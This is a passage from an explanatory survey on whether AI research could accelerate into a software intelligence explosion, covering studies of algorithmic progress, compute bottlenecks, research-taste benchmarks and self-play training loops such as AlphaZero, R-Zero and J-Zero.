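Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for Ho and colleagues' estimate that language-model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same prediction error.

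Most components cut compute by less than a factor of two. Together, the ones they tested cut it by less than a factor of ten, and they estimated that other published improvements would contribute less than another factor of ten. That left a factor of more than 200 unexplained. As in Patel's experiment, the savings overlapped. The individual savings multiply to a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the changes cut compute by a factor of only 7.9.

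The researchers then compared architectures at different sizes. Before the Transformer, language models often used a design called an LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a fairly high prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Switching to the Transformer was therefore a scale-dependent improvement, which helped more as training runs grew. Most of the smaller changes since 2017 did not show this pattern.

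Gundlach and colleagues extended these results to 2023 compute levels and could account for a total gain of 3,360 times. The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers contributed a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, the other major change whose benefit depends on scale, contributed a factor of 3.7. Developers following an earlier formula had been putting too much of their growing budgets into bigger models and too little into more text, and the Chinchilla results showed that both should grow together. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes this change as the correction of a mistake. The change is also hard to classify, because researchers count it as an algorithmic improvement although it consisted largely of using more data.

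Together, the two changes make up 88% of the reconstructed gains, measured in doublings. This is a problem for anyone extending the trend. If nobody had invented anything after the Transformer, but developers had kept increasing their training compute about fourfold a year, a researcher would still have found rapid algorithmic progress when comparing each year's models with an LSTM, but none when comparing them with the first Transformers.

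Gundlach and colleagues based these conclusions on very small models with at most 29 million weights. Epoch AI noted that the researchers had to extrapolate their results across about five orders of magnitude of compute, and that the pattern might change over that range. The researchers also left data out of their totals. Published estimates suggested that better data selection had saved at most a factor of three, but the researchers considered those estimates too uncertain to use. Patel's figure of 12.0 is four times as high, although it covers different years and uses test scores instead of prediction error. The 88% is therefore a share of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct without data, and the share of all software progress would be smaller.

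Davidson had worried that scale-dependent improvements could block a software intelligence explosion, but now thinks they probably matter less. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), Davidson argues that the size of the problem depends on how often developers measure progress. A comparison across a decade counts ten years of compute growth toward an old invention's gains, while a comparison with last year's algorithms counts only one.

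He illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations one year and a better model with 3 × 10^25 the next. Last year's algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3 times. If the company had used the new algorithms with only last year's compute, the model would have matched one trained with the old algorithms and 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a gain of 2.5 times at fixed compute.

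Davidson calls an effect like this small, though he is guessing how companies measure their progress. But in his example it removes about a quarter of the yearly doublings, which could matter if *r* is only slightly above 1. He asks AI companies to publish the figures that would settle the question. Epoch AI had been more pessimistic in February, when its review concluded that scale dependence made a software intelligence explosion less likely but did not rule it out.

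### Evidence from leading companies

Improvements that depend on scale cannot easily explain progress that continues when training runs stop growing. Epoch AI observed that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data were the more likely reason.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, released some of the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities over the past few years, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post by 机器之心. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. But 10^26 operations is still ten million times the compute of the largest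 runs in Patel's experiment.

Kaplan contrasts algorithmic progress with training compute. Gains from data are usually counted as algorithmic progress in this comparison, because cleaner text reduces the compute a model needs just as a better architecture does. His statement is therefore strong evidence that larger training runs were not the main cause of recent progress, but much weaker evidence that new algorithms contributed more than new data.

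He also called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since developers need large amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company might use a lot of compute to generate good training examples and then train an efficient model on them. If researchers count only the compute in the final run, the result looks like a large algorithmic gain. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT.

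Kaplan's figures also show how much models improve after the first stage of training, which neither Patel nor Gundlach and colleagues tested. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same prediction error after the first stage, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had nearly equal errors, but scored 127 and 142.5. Kaplan attributes gains like these to reinforcement learning, which again combines data and algorithms. Millidge counts reinforcement learning as a real algorithmic advance but thinks it depended on data, because models first had to become good enough to solve some of the practice problems.

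The first stage may have changed as well. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for how well its models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. Their measure of error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The faster period began after the last recipe and dataset in Patel's experiment. Bigger runs, better data and better algorithms could all have contributed to the acceleration, so the split between data and models from 2019 to 2025 may no longer hold.

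### Whether gains from data can continue

If most past gains came from better data, such gains might soon run out. Most of the datasets in Patel's experiment are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Better filters select more of the good pages but don't create any, so each improvement leaves less room for the next. Millidge saw signs in 2025 that algorithms were starting to contribute more, and thought this might continue as the easy gains from data slowed.

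Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was more optimistic about the speed of progress. Like Patel, he thinks automated researchers could make many of the same kinds of improvements to training data, because they could train models on different data and compare the results. This needs no new observations of the outside world, and many trials can run at once. Progress that came mainly from data could therefore speed up a lot once AI systems did the research.

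Both views could be right. Suppose better filtering could make training at most eight times more efficient, and human researchers would need three years to achieve this. Automated researchers might do it in three months, but filtering would then have no further gains to offer. The rapid progress could help AI systems find other improvements, but filtering alone couldn't keep the acceleration going.

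Small trials could also mislead automated researchers. If low-quality data harms large models less, the filter that works best on a small model may be too strict for a large one. Checking this would take larger training runs, and a fixed supply of hardware would limit those runs.

But filtering is only one way to improve data. Patel's experiment did not cover newly collected text, expert demonstrations or synthetic data, none of which has to come from existing web pages. Epoch AI raised the possibility that better reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of practice tasks with a way to score the results, could alone drive a software intelligence explosion. It noted that progress through data may depend less on growing training compute than progress through scale-dependent algorithms does, although some data improvements could also be scale-dependent.

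## Whether better reasoning can replace experiments

With a fixed stock of chips, a developer could soon have millions of AI researchers but not millions of times as many experiments. Whether progress accelerates then depends on how far more or better thinking can make up for the shortage of experiments. Yudkowsky thought a good enough reasoner would need very few observations, while Silver and Sutton thought any reasoner would get stuck without new ones. Economists have expressed this disagreement as a formula for AI research and tried to measure how far thinking can replace experiments.

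### Thinking and compute as two inputs

The formula treats research as production from two inputs, labour *L* (human or AI) and experimental compute *K*. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one can stand in for the other. A constant-elasticity production function combines them into a single quantity of research effort, *F*:

*F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)*, where *ρ = (σ − 1)/σ*

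The weight *γ* says how much compute counts relative to labour. If *σ* is exactly 1, the formula becomes *F = K^γ L^(1−γ)*.

Suppose compute and labour have equal weights and both start at 1, then labour grows 1,000-fold while compute stays fixed. With an elasticity of 0.5, *ρ* is −1 and *F* = 1/(0.5 + 0.0005), so output roughly doubles. With an elasticity of 2, *ρ* is 0.5 and *F* = (0.5 + 0.5 × 31.6)^2, so output rises about 266-fold.

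| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With a million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 14 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | about 250,000 |

When the elasticity is below 1, output has a ceiling no matter how much labour is added. The ceiling is 2 at an elasticity of 0.5 but 16 at an elasticity of 0.8, so an elasticity below 1 doesn't rule out a large speed-up.

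*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) applies this to a software intelligence explosion by putting *F* into the growth model in place of labour alone. If the elasticity is above 1, progress accelerates when *r* is above 1, which is the usual condition. If the elasticity is exactly 1, *r* has to be above 1/(1 − *γ*), which is 3 when *γ*, the weight of compute, is two-thirds. That is why Ho and Whitfill divided their estimates of *r* by three under this assumption.

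If the elasticity is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if new ideas get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers would already be enough for an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how companies responded to changing prices. Suppose researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of compute. A company that can easily replace labour with compute will use much more compute per employee. An elasticity of 2 means that compute per employee quadruples, and an elasticity of 0 means that it doesn't change.

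They gathered 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, from various years between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers came from a business database. Wages came from financial statements where available, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements. They used the cost of renting the chips each company was probably using at the time as the price of compute.

The first version of the model uses total research compute as an input and gives an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 2.58. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought much more of it per employee, as expected if compute can replace labour. By this estimate, a shortage of compute would not stop an intelligence explosion.

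The second version replaces compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training runs. It gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments. Although each calculation became cheaper, training runs grew so much that a nearly full-size experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's pay. The companies kept paying for these experiments, which suggests that more staff could not replace them.

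The data are weakest where the two versions differ. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption implies that every company in their data could run the same number of near-frontier experiments each year. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

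Epoch AI gives a very different ratio for the same company and year. It estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with about $500 million going to the final training runs of released models and the rest to experiments, synthetic data and other research. An error of the same size in every year would not change either elasticity, because the calculation absorbs it into a constant. But if the ratio rose or fell over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

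Whitfill and Wu also repeated the analysis with different assumptions. Leaving out the 2024 data, or using only DeepMind's, made little difference. A different way of calculating compute prices lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but it falls below 1, the threshold in their model, while the original estimate was above it. Both later helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their findings inconclusive.

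### Whether experiments must grow with training runs

Which of the two versions is right depends on whether useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs. If a test on a small model reliably shows what will work on a large one, total compute is the right input, and a company can run a great many tests. If only tests near full size are informative, a company with fixed hardware can run very few. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to training runs, but they say it is unclear whether experiments must do so.

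Researchers already extrapolate from small runs to large ones. Whitfill and Wu account for this with *x*, the factor by which an experiment can be smaller than a frontier run and still be informative. If *x* is 1,000, a company with enough research compute for one frontier run can carry out 1,000 experiments instead. A high but constant *x* doesn't remove the bottleneck, because the number of experiments still can't grow with the workforce. *x* would have to keep rising, which could happen if AI systems kept getting better at predicting large-scale results from small trials.

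This also weakens Eth and Davidson's reply that experiments need less compute when software is more efficient. Whitfill and Wu point out that a more efficient algorithm also gets more out of the largest training runs. If an experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of those runs, the number of experiments a company can run stays the same.

The history of AI offers some evidence against a low elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour. In an online discussion of Davidson's work on compute bottlenecks, one commenter estimated that compute for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while research labour had grown perhaps 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. If neither could replace the other, the scarcer input should have become a hard limit by now and companies should have lost interest in buying more of the other, but they pay very high prices for both.

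Davidson found this persuasive when the inputs are labour and total compute. He thought the elasticity should then be above about 0.83, which puts the ceiling at 32 or more in the example with equal weights. He found it less persuasive when the second input is near-frontier experiments, because he guessed that their number had fallen slightly over the decade. So the historical argument doesn't show which version is right.

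A thought experiment from the same discussion applies to both versions. It imagines a company with OpenAI's computers whose researchers think ten times more slowly, and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. This company would surely make much slower progress. It would be a strange coincidence if better and faster thinking helped right up to the level of OpenAI's present staff and then stopped. Davidson thought this was probably the strongest argument against the second version, but not a decisive one. Researchers at real companies ask for more compute, whereas the slower researchers would struggle to use what they had, so a lack of compute may limit real companies even if it wouldn't limit the imagined one.

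Ho and Whitfill proposed experiments to replace arguments of this kind. One set could give researchers compute budgets of random sizes to measure how much innovation depends on compute. A second set would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in larger ones. Only a few companies have enough compute to run the second set at frontier scale.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests varying labour at random, perhaps using AI agents because they cost less than people. Its cheapest proposal is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers might be hard to interpret, because very different elasticities of substitution predict similar results at that scale. If labour and compute have equal weights, doubling only the researchers raises output by 33% with an elasticity of 0.5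 and by 46% with an elasticity of 2. Few managers could tell those gains apart, yet with 1,000 times the labour the predicted outputs differ more than a hundredfold. Multiplying labour by ten would be a much better test, since output would be 1.8 times as high with the lower elasticity and 4.3 times as high with the higher one. A company can do that far more easily with AI agents than with people.

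### Choosing better experiments

The production function includes the number of researchers but not how well they choose experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this part of research taste in AI systems and human experts.

They wrote eight tasks in AI research, such as curating training data and fine-tuning a model. They keep these secret but published an unused task as an example. The example provides about five billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages, from which the researcher must select 500 million to train a small model. The score is the model's average prediction error across the nine languages.

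Each researcher, human or AI, could use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours. The researcher described an experiment in words, a coding agent ran it and reported the results, and the researcher chose what to do next. Everyone had the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in programming skill did not affect the comparison.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. They compared how much computing time the expert and the model needed to reach the same score. If an expert used 40 hours of computing time to reach a score that a model reached with 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 2.3 times the efficiency of the best human attempts. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied so much between tasks. An average attempt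 by the model cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert.

The efficiency of leading models, meaning how quickly they reach a good result, doubled about every three months from December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores kept improving at the same rate as before, doubling about every 14.6 months.

Two further tests address more directly whether thinking can replace experiments. In one, Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while each experiment ran, until the model had produced at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. The model began writing down numerical predictions and deciding in advance what results would make it stop an experiment early. It needed less computing time, and its efficiency was 1.38 times as high, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, which would mean no gain. The total cost rose by 53%.

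In the other test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments before seeing the results. A researcher who already knows how an experiment will turn out doesn't need to run it. The models are compared with a simple guess that the next score will equal the last one. Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors, because training involves chance. The models have closed about half the gap between the simple guess's error and this minimum. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by about October 2030.

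Better choices can make many experiments unnecessary, but not all. For example, if the shortest useful experiment takes an hour, a researcher can reach a result at most 40 times as fast as a rival who needs 40 hours. Within such limits, better taste in choosing experiments has the same effect as more compute, so it could raise a ceiling on progress that extra labour would not.

To show how much this could matter, Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. The share of simulations in which better taste alone kept shortening the time between doublings of research speed rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the general-capability equivalent of the three-month trend will continue, and that skills TasteVal doesn't test will improve just as fast.

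### What TasteVal leaves untested

One skill TasteVal doesn't test is choosing which problem to work on, because it supplies the problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to testing this by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. Agreement with experts is an imperfect measure, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems can sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will work.

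TasteVal also gives researchers a quick and reliable score, which is rare in real research. Jaffe and Sherburn removed the score from four tasks, so models had to devise their own measures of progress. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the human standard. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the comparison was unfair to the model because the experts had the score. Still, a fall of about half would cancel most of Opus 5.5's advantage.

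None of the 540 official AI submissions that the researchers classified contained a component that was new to the published literature. Most either tuned a known method or combined several. None of the experts' submissions contained a new component either: 72% combined existing methods, 20% tuned one and 8% modified a component. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to invent something new. The results show that models can match or beat experts at finding improvements with known ideas, but they give no evidence about whether automated researchers will find the new learning algorithms that Davidson expects.

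The test's largest gap may be scale, because all the experiments ran on a single chip. It therefore can't show whether a model can predict which small-scale results will hold in a frontier training run, which is the skill that would keep Whitfill and Wu's *x* rising.

### How much research can happen at once

Even with plenty of compute, a large workforce has to divide its research into useful pieces. Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that a company can make twice as many goods by duplicating all its factories, but two research teams that do the same work produce only one discovery.

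Standard growth models allow for some duplication of work but still imply that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell considers this implausible for two reasons. Many experiments depend on earlier results, so they can't all run at once. Researchers also have to share findings and avoid repeating each other's work, which gets harder as their number grows.

Suppose a project needs 20 rounds of experiments, each based on the last, and each round takes two days. A thousand extra AI researchers could try more ideas in every round, but if the project still needs 20 rounds, it still takes 40 days. Better judgement may shorten the project even if extra researchers don't, by reducing the number of rounds. A researcher who chose experiments well enough to need only nine rounds would finish in 18 days. TasteVal measures this kind of saving, because each researcher has one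 chip and runs one experiment at a time.

Trammell calls the tools for dividing and recombining research "parallelization technology". Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents is one example. These tools improve too, so the limit on useful workers can rise. He describes three possibilities:

- If the tools improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard models are right.
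- If they improve more slowly than that but still faster than technology in general, an explosion happens later and more slowly.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation raises the speed of progress but doesn't make it keep accelerating.

AI systems should be easier to coordinate than people, because copies can start with the same knowledge and read each other's records immediately. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. But copies also share biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, though developers may eventually be able to make AI researchers more varied than people.

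Nobody has yet measured how quickly the limit rises. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, for the same length of time. The point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work would show the current limit, and repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far those tools raise it. Fixing the time also helps separate the effects of crowding from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

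### From AI research to other sciences

Sourbut and Davidson discussed whether AI systems that became excellent at choosing experiments in AI research would also be good at choosing them in chemistry. Sourbut also asked what exactly would grow explosively. He thought speed certainly could, since systems can easily practise writing fast code. They might also get better at drawing conclusions from a given set of data and at planning how to explore an unfamiliar subject. But he thought such a system would at first be no better than a human expert in fields with abundant data, and no better than a novice in others.

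Sourbut objected that good taste depends on contact with the latest experiments, and Davidson replied that this is just as true of people. Only a small part of a chemist's experience comes from the frontier of the field, so an AI system would need to match only that part.

The reply is strong if AI systems have access to enough new experiments, for instance by learning from every laboratory that uses them. It doesn't help in a field where few experiments happen, or where each takes months, because the field then produces little to learn from, however many copies of the AI are running.

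All eight TasteVal tasks come from AI research, so they can't settle the disagreement, but Jaffe and Sherburn found a weakness in Claude Fable 5.1 that would matter in any science. The best human experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. The model rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. The experts also usually changed one thing at a time, while the model often bundled several training runs into one experiment. Such habits are among the easiest parts of taste to transfer between fields. A system without them would waste more time in a chemistry laboratory, where a false lead can take up weeks of work, than on a chip, where it can repeat a test within hours.

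## Whether AI systems can produce their own training data

An AI system might be able to generate much of the data it learns from, even if thinking can't replace every experiment. A data loop is closed if it keeps running without new examples from outside. In a closed loop, the system has to set its own tasks, check its attempts, learn from those that pass and move on to harder tasks.

Each step can go wrong. If every attempt at a task passes, or none does, the learning algorithm has no basis for favouring some attempts over others. If the check accepts wrong answers, the system learns its own mistakes.

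### Games with exact rules

The best-known closed loops are DeepMind's game-playing programs. AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go in 2017 without studying any human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the best version of AlphaGo Zero so far produced training games by playing against itself. Each newly trained version then played the best one and replaced it if it won 55% of their games. The paper's own program, AlphaZero, dropped this contest and continually updated a single network.

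AlphaZero began with random weights, so its first games were nonsense. It learned much as AlphaGo did, but a single network both suggested moves and predicted the result, and the search ran 800 simulations of play from each position. When the game ended, training adjusted the weights to reduce this error (leaving out a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large):

*error = (z − v)² − π · log p*

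Here *z* is the actual result and *v* is the predicted one, so the first part trains the network to judge positions. The search's move probabilities are *π* and the network's are *p*, so the second part trains it to imitate the search. The network played both sides, so its opponent improved exactly as fast as it did, and nobody had to set the difficulty.

| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Result over 100 games |
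|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 60 wins and 40 losses against AlphaGo Zero after three days' training |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. It could learn this quickly because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate about 1,360 chess games a second, and 64 newer chips to train the network on those games.

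DeepMind also gave AlphaZero the exact rules, so the games it simulated were real games. The program could work out the position after any move, recognise the end of a game and identify the winner without error. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls the result a form of general learning, but one limited to three games. In most work, nobody can write down exactly what will follow each action, and people may disagree about whether the outcome was good.

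### Answers from the model, problems from people

Mathematics and coding are closer to games, because a program can often check the final answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied on this when it trained R1-Zero, a language model it released in January 2025. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions and rewarded its existing V3 model for answers that matched known ones, code that ran correctly, and output in the right format.

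R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). Taking the most common of many answers to each question raised it to 86.7%. But R1-Zero's explanations were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. To fix this, DeepSeek added more training stages, including one on about 800,000 examples, a mix of an intermediate model's best answers and other material. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the finished model, R1, scored 79.8% on the same test.

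The model produced its own solutions, but the problems and reference answers came from outside. A model that improves in this way eventually runs out of problems that are hard enough.

### Models that set their own problems

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a model writes its own training problems as well as solving them. It proposes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The computer rejects programs that crash, use unsafe functions or give different results on two runs. The model then has to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that makes the program produce a given output, or infer the program from several examples of inputs and outputs.

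The model earns 1 − *s* for proposing a problem if a share *s* of its attempts to solve it succeed, but nothing if *s* is 0 or 1. The loop began with one program that returned its input. On standard tests of coding and mathematics, a model with 3 billion weights gained 5.7 points, one with 7 billion gained 10.2 and one with 14 billion gained 13.2. The 7-billion model's average mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although it had practised only on code. It also beat the best earlier model of its size by 1.8 points overall, although some earlier models of that size had learned from tens of thousands of problems selected by people.

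The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage of training, because the models had already learned to program from human writing. The 14-billion-parameter model gained more than the 7-billion-parameter model, but the two started with almost the same average score (40.1 and 40.2), so the extra gain seems to have come from size. Acceleration requires better models to gain more from each round, which makes the pattern across sizes less encouraging than it looks, and larger models need more compute.

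*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removes the computer check on answers. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and another copy, the Solver, answers each one ten times. The system treats the most common answer as correct. It keeps a question only if between three and seven attempts gave that answer, then trains the Solver to give it. The Challenger's reward is highest when half the attempts give the most common answer, and is reduced when the Challenger repeats itself.

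A 4-billion-weight model made most of its progress in the first round, and the fourth round wiped out about 40% of the total gain:

| Round | Average mathematics score | Share of the system's answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 42.6 | |
| 1 | 48.1 | 71% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 49% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42% |

The last column is approximate, because Huang and colleagues treated the answers of another model, GPT-4o, as correct. In a separate sample of questions that had passed the filter, accuracy fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds. Voting makes this kind of decline likely as questions get harder. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, a majority of nine attempts will be right 73% of the time, but if it is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy to 27%.

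Larger models kept improving for longer. The smallest, with 0.6 billion weights, peaked after one round. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero on a 4-billion-weight model for 15 rounds. Its accuracy peaked in the fourth round and began a lasting decline in the ninth.

### Why the loops level off

Loops with exact checkers also level off, so wrong answers can't be the whole explanation. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied formal mathematics, where a program called Lean checks every proof. They found that a model can make problems hard by making them convoluted. When they rewarded the problem-writing model only for difficulty, more than 80% of its problems eventually required proving that at least one of several statements was true. Practice on these problems did little to help the solving model prove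 the theorems the researchers wanted.

To solve this, they showed the problem-writer a theorem that the solver hadn't yet proved and asked for an easier, related one. Another copy of the model, the Guide, scored each problem for relevance and clarity. After 200 rounds on 3,323 target theorems, a 7-billion-weight model had solved more of them than a 671-billion-weight model could with four tries per theorem. But the comparison was uneven, because the smaller model had generated about 6.3 million attempted proofs during training. In a fairer comparison, the researchers estimated that the new method would eventually solve 7% more of the theorems than ordinary reinforcement learning would, a useful but modest gain.

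The researchers also had to help by reading the generated problems during a long trial run and instructing the Guide to mark down the flaws they found. This fits Javed's view that human experts still decide which synthetic data are worth generating.

A mathematical model gives more grounds for optimism. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) treats theorems as points in a network, with links between related ones. If the network is well connected, the set of proved theorems can grow exponentially, because each new proof brings more theorems within reach. But the number of proved theorems includes convoluted ones like those Bailey and colleagues found, so it may grow much faster than useful ability. Chen and Li propose a measure of diversity to steer the problem-writer away from convoluted theorems.

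The problems a model generates can also stop being new. Wang and colleagues trained a small language model on each round's questions and answers, then measured how much worse it predicted those of the next round. If it predicted both equally well, the next round probably contained little new. In their R-Zero run, the difference reached zero in round three, while accuracy peaked in round four and began its lasting decline in round nine. They propose stopping training once the difference has stayed near zero for two rounds, which prevents the decline but doesn't restart progress.

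Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, explain why a model can learn anything from a closed loop. Processing the information already in a model's weights adds none in a strict mathematical sense, but it can make that information easier to use. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is quick, while recovering them from the product can be extremely slow, so a model can set a hard problem whose answer it already knows.

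Practice on such problems helps only if the solver can find a pattern in them. Liu and colleagues argue that lasting progress needs a problem-writer and checker that improve along with the solver, a model whose capacity grows, and new information from outside.

### Model collapse and unreliable checkers

Models that train on their own unfiltered output can suffer model collapse, in which each generation reproduces a narrower range of material than the last. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 1,000 documents to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 37%, and in that case no later model can learn about it. If every generation trains only on 1,000 documents from the one before, the chance that all mentions of the disease have disappeared after ten generations is about 84%.

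Developers can keep the original documents in the training data so that the disease never disappears from it. Forethought notes that, with current methods, purely synthetic data often works less well than a mixture of synthetic and human data. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the average score on seven mathematics tests was 49.9 with self-generated data, 50.6 with human-labelled data and 51.0 with both. Training on self-generated data first and human data afterwards worked better still. Real data can preserve old knowledge, but the model still needs another source of new knowledge.

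A checker can remove wrong answers, but if it is imperfect, a larger share of the solutions it passes will be wrong as problems get harder. Suppose it passes every correct solution and 2% of wrong ones. On problems that the model solves half the time, 98% of the solutions that pass are correct. On problems that it solves once in 100 tries, only about a third are. Successful training moves the model on to harder problems, where the checker is least useful.

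Outside mathematics and coding, the judge is often another model, and Chen and colleagues point out that its competence then limits the loop. In *SCOPE*, Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to make judging easier by basing each task on a document. A fixed copy of the original model reads the document, writes a marking scheme and grades the answers. Scores on open-ended tasks rose by up to 10.4 points, and the gains roughly matched or exceeded those from training on 9,000 selected prompts. The quality of the marking schemes was the main limit.

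Other recent systems also use outside material, though they need less human labour. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes one that uses labelled examples and two that draw on documents. The search agents in *Dr. Zero* (2026) look up information while they practise, and match or beat strong agents that learned from supervised examples.

Documents help less when the missing knowledge comes from messy practical work. Transformer reports that sceptics think synthetic data can't fill this gap, because a model that doesn't understand such work can't generate realistic examples of it.

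### Iterated amplification

Many of these loops follow the pattern of iterated amplification, in which a new model learns to produce directly the answers that an older one could reach only with extra time, copies or tools. Examples of amplification include AlphaZero's use of search to improve on its network's output and R-Zero's use of voting to improve on a single attempt. The scheme works only if the amplified answers are better than the model's first ones and training preserves most of the improvement.

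*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model gives better answers when a task is split into parts. Claude Opus 4.8 compared the model's combined answer with its direct answer. In the first round, the combined answer won only 21% of the time, because the model couldn't reliably solve even the parts. It won more than half the comparisons from the fourth round, and later about 70% to 80%. A training loop that depends on splitting tasks to get better answers may therefore need a fairly capable model to start with.

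J-Zero trains its judge on these comparisons. It also teaches the judge to prefer answers from the Solver, which is trained to answer well, over those from the Challenger, which is trained only to write hard tasks. The judge can therefore improve without learning from its own scores. J-Zero improved through all ten rounds, while R-Zero and a similar system peaked after two. J-Zero gained 9.5 points on tests with checkable answers and 11.2 on open-ended ones.

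A version of J-Zero with a fixed judge kept up with the full system for about three rounds, then stopped improving. It finished 1.7 points behind on checkable tests, which suggests that J-Zero made roughly four-fifths of its gain on those tests in the first three rounds. Improving the judge kept progress going but didn't accelerate it. J-Zero also didn't start from nothing, because its judge began as an existing model that had already learned a lot about what makes a good answer.

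### Going beyond the best human data

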